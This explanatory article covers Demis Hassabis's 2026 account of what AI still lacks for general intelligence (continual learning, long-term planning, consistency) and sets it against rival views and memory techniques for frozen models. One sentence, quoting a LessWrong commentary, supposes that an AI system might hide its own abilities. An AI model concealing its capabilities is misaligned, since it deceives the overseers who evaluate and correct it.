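# Continual learning, consistency and long-term planning: what Demis Hassabis says AI still lacks for general intelligence

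## What Hassabis said in New Delhi

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told an audience in New Delhi that AI systems still fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in three ways. They do not keep learning after release, they cannot plan over years, and their performance is uneven. AGI usually means a machine whose intelligence would be as broad as a person's. Researchers disagree about its exact definition, and even more about how far off it is and what present methods lack, but Hassabis has taken a fairly definite position on the last two questions. A British neuroscientist and former game designer, he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins.

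He was referring to foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best known.

Hassabis spoke at the India AI Impact Summit, which brought governments, companies and researchers together from 16 to 20 February. He gave the first of four keynotes at the summit's research symposium on 18 February, according to Dataquest's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026). The keynote was a conversation with Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Asked whether current systems match human intelligence, Hassabis answered "I don't think we are there yet", according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*.

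The Tribune's *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans* (2026) has the longest quotations from the session. Hassabis began with continual learning, in which a system gains lasting knowledge or skill from experience after release. He said that developers train today's systems in various ways, and that the systems are then "kind of frozen" and released. He wanted them to keep learning from experience and to adapt to the person and task at hand. He also said that current systems can plan over the short term but cannot plan years ahead the way people do.

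He spent longer on consistency, which he called "probably one of the biggest issues". He described today's systems as "jagged intelligences", very good at some things, poor at others, and sometimes poor even at the things they are good at. For example, he said, they can reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for top school-age mathematicians, yet slip on elementary problems "if you pose the question in a certain way". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, he argued that a human expert who has mastered a hard problem does not fail at easier versions of it.

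Hardly anyone disputes that models stay frozen, which is a fact about how companies build and release them. His criticisms of planning and consistency concern performance, so new models can make them outdated.

### How a model is made, and why it stays frozen

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's output is noise. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous store of text, much of it from the internet, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01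 gives an error of about 4.6. The software works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months. Predicting text well requires a lot of grammatical and factual knowledge and some ability to follow an argument, so the weights come to encode all of these. In a conversation at Stanford transcribed by McDowell (2026), Hassabis called the success with language probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years for him, because a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world.

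A pretrained network continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a reward or a penalty, and training then adjusts its weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. A chatbot's reward may come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Hassabis suggested at Stanford that the human testers also pass on a very small part of their own grounding in the physical world each time they approve or reject an answer.

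Then the company stops changing the weights and releases the model. Everyone who uses that version gets the same weights, and nothing a user types alters them. Any information the model needs about a particular user or task has to fit into its context window, which is the text, images or video it can take into account at one time. A model can follow a rule in the window that is new to it, which looks a lot like learning. Once the rule drops out of the window, the model stops following it, unless other software has saved the rule and puts it back.

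Hassabis described the limits of this arrangement the day before the New Delhi talk, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. In the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he compared the context window to working memory, which in people holds about seven items at once. Gemini's context window holds a million tokens, but about 20 minutes of video fills it, and the model has to search through all of the tokens although most are irrelevant. He called this "brute force". Human memory keeps the moments that matter and lets most of the rest go, and he thought that forgetting might be one of the missing ingredients. DeepMind was researching how to judge a memory's future usefulness when storing it.

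In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said that all the leading laboratories are working on how to keep training models after release. But people have not yet figured out, he said, how to integrate new learning into a system that took months to train. The brain manages it, probably in part by replaying the day's memories during sleep and absorbing some of what they contain. In a neural network, the same weights serve many purposes, so changing them to fit new material can damage existing abilities.

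### Reinforcement learning on top

In New Delhi, Hassabis said that foundation models such as Gemini would be "a critical part of the ultimate AGI solution", with "a lot of interesting reinforcement learning on top" (quoted in Panda, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). He thought it made sense to learn all the existing information first, "almost like a model of how the world works", and then add reinforcement learning and planning. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he left open whether foundation models would be enough by themselves.

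DeepMind's earliest success had much the same structure. At Stanford, Hassabis recalled how the company, then nearly out of money, tried to get a program to play the 1970s video game Pong using only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. The program lost 21–0 for months before it won a point, and eventually it won whole games. A deep neural network found the patterns in the pixels, and reinforcement learning built on that network made the decisions. In the New Delhi proposal, a foundation model would replace that network and bring knowledge of far more than one game. The reward is harder to carry over, because a plan that runs for years may give no clear sign of success until the end, while Pong keeps score throughout.

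Accounts of the talk also connect the proposal with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis very probably mentioned it on stage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists AlphaGo among the early breakthroughs that shaped his thinking, and Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an unsigned summary, says he cited Move 37, the program's most famous surprise in that match. But in his quoted sentences about the way forward, he mentions only Gemini, reinforcement learning and planning. The reference to planning techniques from game-playing systems comes from the reporter's paraphrase.

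When the newsletter Big Technology asked Hassabis how to solve continual learning, he pointed to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, successors of AlphaGo, and said the question was whether such work could be blended with big foundation models. He said that games are much easier than "the messy real world" and that he did not know whether the techniques would scale to it.

Hassabis has a commercial interest in foundation models. Google sells Gemini, and he said in Bengaluru that roughly half of his team worked on immediate priorities of that sort. He also told that audience that building such models was on the shortest path to AGI. His list of what they lack is more credible because it was less convenient for a company that sells them.

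### What he means by general intelligence

In Bengaluru Hassabis gave almost the same list, including the Olympiad example, but put "true creativity" first. He also mentioned creativity in New Delhi, as something that current systems had yet to reach. He had explained the term earlier in the Bengaluru conversation, saying that many scientists are technically excellent but that finding something new depends on asking the right question and forming one's own hypothesis. He thought this was probably the hardest thing for a machine to mimic. At Stanford he granted that AlphaGo had produced a novel idea when it found strategies that Go players had missed for centuries, but he added that there are levels of creativity beyond that.

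These items all follow from his definition of AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", which he says has not changed in the 20 to 30 years he has worked on the subject. He called this a "quite high bar". A system that lacks even one of those capabilities does not meet it, however strong the system is elsewhere. He takes human beings as the measure because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He also regards the brain as roughly a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation that can be written down as a procedure. NDTV described AGI as AI that can reason like a human and solve problems beyond its training data. Someone using this looser standard could accept everything Hassabis said about the gaps and still conclude that AGI has arrived.

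In both New Delhi and Bengaluru, Hassabis proposed testing whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. (The Bengaluru transcript gives the year as 1950, evidently by mistake; Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him in New Delhi with the right year.) By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and noticed that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had also developed the geometry of curved spaces. Nobody had yet combined these into a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. A model would have to work out that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, then find the mathematics for a new one. Hassabis said in February that AI systems at the time clearly could not do this.

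The test is attractive because the training data cannot contain the answer if the cutoff is strict. But it has weaknesses as a test of Hassabis's own definition. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might show only that the model had too little to learn from. Hassabis said in New Delhi that the brain needs far less data than AI does and "doesn't need the entire internet to learn". A pass would be extraordinary, but it would be only one discovery in one field. The same model might still get a reworded sum wrong or be unable to remember its discovery a week later. The test seems better suited to measuring creativity than the three gaps he listed in New Delhi, though in Bengaluru he called it a true test of whether we have a full AGI system.

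### A forecast that keeps moving closer

Before the summit, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). At the symposium on 18 February he said five to eight years, which means 2031 to 2034. In a speech at the summit the next day, which Digital Watch transcribed, he said "maybe within the next five years". The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In a conversation at Stanford published in June, he said 2030, plus or minus a year, or roughly three to five years away.

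By October, Hassabis had shortened his estimate for AGI to two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer", he told the Wall Street Journal, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*. The new estimate would put AGI in 2028 or 2029, about three years sooner than the middle of the range he gave in New Delhi eight months before.

Hassabis gave different figures on successive days in February, which suggests that no single figure deserves much weight. The trend is still clear, and it does not come from a looser standard for general intelligence, because Kanchwala reports the October forecast with the same definition and the same 1911 test. Hassabis explained the trend at Stanford by saying that agents, models that act in steps and use tools, had become useful in people's work that year, and that several developments had come sooner than he expected.

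On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He told staff he believed AGI was close. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, the model Hassabis had proposed to build on.

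## The main views on what is missing

Several equally qualified people reject some part of Hassabis's account of what AI lacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that existing methods may close the gaps without any breakthrough. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, think that language models are the wrong thing to build on. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, says that the AGI era has already begun. Each of them has a company whose prospects depend on the answer, so their confidence is weak evidence and their views have to be judged on the reasons they give.

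### Hassabis: one or two more breakthroughs

Hassabis gave the fullest account of his position at Davos, about a month before New Delhi. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him as saying that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He expected them to bring continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He granted that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, though he would bet against it if pushed. He was sure that foundation models would be the key component of any final AGI system, and said the only debate was whether they would be the only component. He said he disagreed with LeCun for treating them as "some kind of dead end".

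Hassabis puts learning first because he considers it part of what "general" means. He thinks a general system can acquire new knowledge in any domain, and he said that learning "is synonymous with intelligence". By that standard, a model that stops learning on release lacks something essential, however much it knows. When Kantrowitz suggested that today's models have a "goldfish brain", Hassabis agreed that nobody had solved the problem. He called Personal Intelligence, a feature Google had released the week before, "baby steps" because he wanted more than a user's data in the context window. Ideally, he said, the technique would change the model itself over time.

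Hassabis tied long-term planning to world models, which are learned models that predict what happens next, including what follows from an action. A video generator such as Google's Veo can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene, and he took this as a sign that it has some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave. A system with a better world model could simulate many courses of action and compare them before acting, which is what a robot needs to do. His example of a long human plan was spending four years on a degree to get a better job ten years from now. Planning a career differs from predicting a physical scene more than he made it sound, because a career depends on employers, money and other people's choices, and knowing how liquids and objects behave is not much help in predicting those.

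Hassabis also allowed that general intelligence may include parts that are not neural networks. He described AlphaGo and AlphaFold as hybrids and said that some of DeepMind's most important work combines neural networks with methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by exploring possible sequences of moves. The newer AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary methods, which keep the best candidate solutions and vary them. A breakthrough in his sense could therefore be a new way of combining parts that DeepMind already has.

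His list has changed as models have improved. In a January 2025 interview, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, it still included reasoning in general, hierarchical planning (dividing a plan into successively smaller plans), long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. By Davos he was asking for better long-term reasoning. In May 2026 he told Semafor that agents were starting to work, that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was accelerating some areas of science and mathematics, though none of those advances is learning after release. He also said he could imagine an AI planning in images instead of text, as people do, and that this was "almost certainly going to be needed".

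The Forum post questions whether the list is consistent with his forecasts. Hassabis seems unsure whether the list is complete, yet he expects solutions within a few years to problems that researchers have studied for decades. The post mentions papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning from the early 1990s. A problem's age is weak evidence that a solution is far off, since researchers had also worked on computer Go for decades before AlphaGo won. But the post's proposal to forecast each missing capability separately is a good one. If two independent breakthroughs each have a 50% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is only 25%. Hassabis's forecasts also haven't moved steadily in one direction. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, but at Davos he said five to ten.

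### Amodei: existing methods may be enough

Amodei's case starts from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, that he still holds to it. The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at any scale, and numerical adjustments that keep training stable. Predicting the next token is one such objective, and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning is another. Amodei said that Anthropic sees the same kind of scaling with reinforcement learning. Scores on a wide variety of tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training raises them by about the same amount.

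Amodei's main evidence is the history of OpenAI's early models, which he watched from inside the company. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of web pages and began to generalize, even continuing patterns that were not in its training data. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it would fill in a plausible price for the next one, which amounts to a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. Developers began with contest mathematics, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task. He thinks they do not have to cover every skill, because a model that has practiced enough different ones will manage the rest.

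Amodei relies on the context window for anything a model must learn on the spot. He said a million tokens is a lot and would take a person days or weeks to read. That is consistent with a rough calculation, since a million tokens is around 750,000 words of English, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. But six months in a full-time job is roughly 1,000 hours, twenty times as long. Amodei himself described learning in context as a little weaker and more short-term than how people learn on the job. He thought engineers could lengthen the window, since the main obstacles were the memory needed to serve long contexts and the need to train on them.

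Amodei said that broad training and learning in context together "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can do any work that people do through a computer. He had a hunch, at about even odds, that this would arrive within one to three years. He still had doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He also saw a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. He agrees with Hassabis that AI still lacks continual learning, but not about how much depends on solving it.

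Models need trillions of tokens of training, but nobody hears or reads trillions of words in a lifetime. This is awkward for Amodei, who called it a genuine puzzle but guessed that it did not matter. He said that a network starts from random weights, while a brain starts with a structure that evolution gave it, so pretraining has to supply some of what evolution provides as well as some of what a person learns growing up. Patel asked why, if models learn so well in context, companies build special environments to teach them to use particular programs such as Slack. Amodei answered that the purpose was breadth, as with the web pages that trained GPT-2.

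Patel had argued the opposite in June 2025, in an essay on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing the podcast, and concluded that it was hard to get normal humanlike labor out of the models because they lacked some fundamental abilities. He stressed continual learning in particular. He disagreed with people who held that the AI systems of that time would transform the economy even if progress stopped, and that big companies were slow to use them only because their managers were stodgy.

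He told Amodei that a model asked to choose the best clips from a transcript might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he had no way to help it improve over time, as he could with an employee. His human video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's preferences. In most jobs, he said, a new hire is not very useful for the first few months and becomes valuable by building up an understanding of the work. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, counters that once its author works out how to get an AI to do something, the job is done. That holds best for tasks that stay the same, whereas a podcast's audience and its host's tastes change.

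Amodei's best counterexample was programming. He said some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and users of its coding agent seldom complained that the model lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel thought programming was a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that if reading the codebase gives the model everything a new engineer would have taken six months to learn, then learning in context has substituted for learning on the job.

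Both seem partly right. A frozen model can read what a worker needs to know if people have written it down, and many companies could write down far more than they do. But Patel's editors learn much of their trade from corrections, and some of what they learn may be hard to put into words. Patel also cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down by about 20 percent. That result is too old to be strong evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity, including those Amodei reported from his staff.

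### Sutton, Silver and LeCun: a different foundation

Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning". "All learning is continual", he says in Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he thinks the field has become weird if it needs the adjective. People and animals learn while they act, with no separate training phase after which the learning stops.

Sutton and Amodei both appeal to "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which Sutton argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Amodei told Patel that his own hypothesis is basically the same. But Sutton regards imitating human text as another way of relying on human knowledge. Patel raised a further objection with Amodei, while warning that Sutton might not put it that way. He argued that a system with the true core of human learning would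 not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, plus special practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. He suggested that if developers have to build in such skills one by one, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

Sutton set out an alternative with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that human data can take a system only so far, because new theorems and discoveries are by definition not in it. They wanted agents that learn from one long stream of experience and can still use in October what they learned in March. The agents would act in the world as well as talk about it, and their rewards would come from measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks. With this last point, they were criticizing how companies train chatbots. When a human rater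 scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, the model learns what the rater expects to work. For example, a rater can only guess whether a cake recipe is good until someone bakes the cake and tastes it.

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their central argument, which they call the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains all the other agents. An agent therefore cannot store the right response to every situation and has to rely on approximations. The best approximation changes as the agent encounters different parts of the world, so the agent does better to keep updating its approximation than to settle on one for the whole world. If the argument is sound, a larger training run cannot remove the need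 to keep learning. A simulator cannot either, because it is also smaller than the world, and for this reason Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

The hypothesis is persuasive, but it shows only that something in the agent has to keep changing, not that the weights must. A model with frozen weights can also update its picture of the world by rewriting its own notes. Sutton's case for changing the weights therefore depends on the further claim that notes cannot hold everything worth learning. He also needs a way to keep changing the weights without ruining what they already encode. He calls that problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method he and his colleagues developed. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters (essentially weights) that never stops learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power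 of a human brain. The company has not yet shown such a system.

LeCun has a different complaint, that language models learn from text, whereas people learn most of what they know about the world in other ways. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He answered that the teenager already has a world model, learned mostly by watching, and so does not need to drive off a cliff to find out what would happen. He proposed training a system to predict in outline how a scene will develop, ignoring details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The system would then plan by trying out actions in that model and choosing those with the best predicted outcome. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue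 world models.

The members of this camp all oppose the leading laboratories, but they disagree about how a system should learn. Sutton and Silver put reward at the center, so their agent learns mainly by acting and seeing how well it did. LeCun wants a system to learn mostly by observation and use reinforcement learning sparingly, because trial and error is a slow way to learn how the world works. Sutton also thinks learning can never stop, whereas a machine of LeCun's design could in principle plan quite well with a world model that had stopped learning, at least until the world changed.

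They also disagree about the value of language models. Sutton said that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, a higher estimate than his reputation would suggest. In 2025, Silver and Sutton cited the success of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated millions of its own by reinforcement learning. That approach is close to what Hassabis proposed in New Delhi. Hassabis also shares LeCun's belief in world models, and hopes to combine video, images and text in a single Gemini model. He and LeCun disagree about whether a language model can be the base to which the other components are added.

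### AGI already, on a lower bar

In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that the machines Alan Turing envisioned had arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This is a lower bar than Hassabis's "all". They held that no bright line separates systems that have general intelligence from those that lack it, and that people should judge machines as they judge each other, by behavior, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside to verify understanding. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the argument at length.

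The comment's replies to objections bear directly on Hassabis's list. Chen and colleagues answered the objection that models need far more data than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. They compared models that act only when asked to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent although it only answered questions. They also argued that models don't need bodies to be intelligent, since Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence. Without denying these gaps, they argued that such gaps do not disqualify a system from being generally intelligent.

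The chess example is about slow learning, though, and a released model is closer to a chess master who can no longer learn anything new. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, accepted that comparison. He likened language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave a person unable to form lasting memories, and said that people with such deficits can still have general intelligence. That seems right, but calling a model generally intelligent doesn't tell us whether it can do a particular job. A person with severe amnesia may be highly intelligent and still be unable to do the job that Patel's editors do.

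Other philosophers at Daily Nous criticized the argument itself. Daniel Story noted that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favor of humans. Tim Maudlin used an old counterexample, an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible input. The table would pass any test of conversation without being intelligent, so behavior alone cannot be the criterion for intelligence. Maudlin thinks how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that using this evidence is not prejudice. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that has shaped thinking about AI since Turing, and says that AGI is here only "if we squint". These are serious objections to calling a machine intelligent, but they matter less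 to an employer, who could still use a table that always gave the right reply.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman closed a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios also reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had arrived in bits and pieces. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra* quotes him as saying that people looking back in a couple of years will date its creation to "about this time". He was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, where he said that the previous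 model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

Brockman could point to a large improvement on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 66 percent on the standard version, compared with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous best model. With a more elaborate set of tools around the model, Astra scored 99.9 percent. But Forlini also recalls that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as humans, and Brockman did not try to show that Astra meets that definition.

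The Stratechery interviewer suggested that agents had recently leapt forward because they could write things down, and asked Brockman whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. He replied that the important thing was whether the whole system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and called it a detail whether memory sits in the weights, in a scratchpad of notes or somewhere else. Two years earlier, he said, people at OpenAI would have said that this required very long context windows, but notes with shorter windows had turned out to go "unreasonably far".

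Yet he also described a drawback of notes. During 2026, OpenAI's staff had carefully written what they call skills, instructions that show its models the right way to do things at the company. Some of these made Astra perform worse, because it could find better approaches than the ones in the instructions. Advice written for one model can therefore hold back the next until somebody notices and deletes it.

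Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a claim about as strong as Brockman's. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that when asked on a podcast on 6 September how many years away AGI was, Huang said he thought it was here now. He added that the chance of thousands of agents building a company like Nvidia by themselves was still zero. Amodei had rejected such claims in February, telling Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepts this, except that a laboratory might hide such a system, or the system might hide its own abilities.

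Hassabis was blunter at Davos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Kantrowitz he wished people could agree that we had more or less passed AGI already. Hassabis replied that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". He also wondered why companies that thought AGI was near would bother with advertising. That criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the computing power for AGI would be expensive and advertisements help to pay for it.

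Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has the most useful vocabulary for this dispute. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his two levels of AGI. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. When he explained these levels, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. In November 2026 he raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

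### Where the views really part

Much of the argument is about what AGI means, as Legg's scale makes clear. His full AGI is nearly the same as what Hassabis means by AGI, while Chen and colleagues are defending something closer to minimal AGI. Someone could accept both that minimal AGI exists and that full AGI needs a breakthrough. Hassabis sometimes sets an even higher standard, as he did at Davos, where he added physical skill and mentioned elite athletes. People who disagree only about the definition would make the same predictions about what a given system can do next year, so no experiment could settle their disagreement. Four other disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word AGI.

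One disagreement is over whether learning has to change the weights. Hassabis and Sutton think it does, or at least should. Amodei thinks a long enough context may provide most of the learning needed, and Brockman has no preference about where the memory is stored. They would expect different results from an agent that spends six months in one job with frozen weights and a growing file of notes. On Brockman's view, the agent should keep getting better at the job, as a good employee does, while on Sutton's it should pick up facts and preferences quickly and then level off, because practice would never make it more skilled.

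There is also disagreement about why models perform unevenly. Hassabis takes it as a sign that they lack something. "There's something missing still", he says in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, a transcript of an earlier interview, where he also remarks that the models could not yet play a decent game of chess. Amodei's account of GPT-1 suggests instead that a model is weak wherever its training was thin, so broader training should also repair weaknesses that nobody targeted. If Hassabis is right, developers will keep fixing one weak spot only to find another nearby.

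Hassabis expects planning over months and years to need a world model, perhaps one that works in images, and LeCun would build the whole system around one. Amodei sees no need for a special mechanism. His worry about a mission to Mars is that nobody can check the plan quickly enough to train a model on the result. If he is right that the problem is a shortage of feedback, models should gradually plan further ahead as they train on longer tasks. If a mechanism is missing, progress should stall at some task length, however much training developers add.

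The last disagreement is about Hassabis's own remedy, which is to plan by search on top of a foundation model. Search tries many possibilities and keeps the good ones, so it needs a way to tell what an action will lead to and whether the result is good. The rules of Go supply both, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof. Outside such domains, LeCun proposes a learned world model that predicts the results, and Silver and Sutton propose a reward taken from measurements in the world.

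## How far a model can learn while its weights stay fixed

Greg Brockman and Richard Sutton would expect different results from an agent that spent six months in one job with frozen weights and a growing file of notes. Shorter experiments already give some idea of who is right. Such an agent can hold new experience in its context window, write notes and reread them later, or look things up in a larger store of records. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of professional tasks for AI agents, has a compact definition of learning that covers all of these. A learner consists of weights θ and a stored state s, and each new piece of experience e can change either or both:

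(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

U is the update procedure. In a frozen model θ never changes, so everything the system learns must be stored in s. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, stores s and selects which parts to place in the context window. The model can use a note or a record only after the harness has put it there, so the window's weaknesses affect all three methods.

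### One job over several weeks

In one of the exam's tasks, a chip company uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design, and newer versions contain bug and security fixes. The agent has to list what changed and find out which fixes affect the company's chip. It then measures the error that a known bug causes in one of the chip's counters. Next it adapts the fixes to the old design, using its earlier finding that one of them needs a signal the old design lacks, and reruns its counter tests. After a security review, it writes a notice for customers about faults in two chips. One of these chips is even older, and the agent has to repeat its earlier tests on it. An engineer would probably need several weeks for the task.

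If the whole job fitted in the context window, the model would have the exact text of every file, test result and message, including details that nobody had thought important. But source code and simulation logs fill a window quickly, and a new session starts with an empty one. When the window fills, the harness has to drop the oldest material or summarize it, and a summary that includes the missing signal may leave out the approaches that failed before the agent noticed it.

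The agent can save notes that outlast the session, which might include the list of fixes, the finding about the signal and a skill file with the commands for running the simulator. It loses whatever it did not write down, perhaps an odd counter reading from the second week that would have explained a fault in the older chip. Notes also preserve conclusions better than they preserve skill gained through practice. After a month on the job, a human engineer reads such test results faster and can often tell at a glance which ones look wrong, whereas the model has to work from its instructions each time.

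A retrieval system can keep nearly everything, because storage is cheap. The harness searches the store for passages that resemble the current question and copies the best matches into the window. If the question about the older chip is worded too differently from the record made weeks before, the search misses it. Standard retrieval may also return passages in any order, which makes it harder for the agent to work out when a bug first appeared.

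Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, tried to solve the ordering problem by storing events in a network whose links record the order of events. The strength of a link is e^(−λ|tᵢ − tⱼ|), so links are weaker between events further apart in time, and λ sets how quickly the strength falls. Their program finds the events that best match a question, follows links from those to nearby events, and gives the model the most relevant ones with their dates. The gain was modest for the added complexity. With a small frozen Llama model, the program ordered events about 5 percent more accurately than standard retrieval.

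Many systems now mix these methods. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how retrieval has grown from looking things up into a memory the agent also writes to, and how fixed sets of tools have become libraries of skills that agents write for themselves. The paper counts these changes as continual learning, alongside changes to the weights, if the system keeps what it gains. Thinking longer about a single query does not qualify, since it usually leaves the system unchanged.

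### Hassabis's objection to brute force

Before he founded DeepMind, Hassabis studied memory and the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering events. In Bengaluru he said that AI developers are "badly approximating the hippocampus" with the context window, according to IISc. He considered the context window a poor substitute for episodic memory, the memory of particular events.

At the rate Hassabis gave for video, a million tokens for every 20 minutes, an eight-hour day would take 24 million tokens and a month of 20 working days nearly half a billion. He granted that computers might one day have billions of units of memory, but said that searching it would still take computation. In the standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so reading 24 million tokens takes about 576 times as many comparisons as reading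 one million. Engineers have found ways to reduce this computation, but a longer window still requires more of it.

Video fills a context window unusually fast. Hassabis was thinking of Project Astra, a DeepMind assistant meant for smart glasses (unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The same window holds days of reading, so an agent that works mostly with documents fills it much more slowly.

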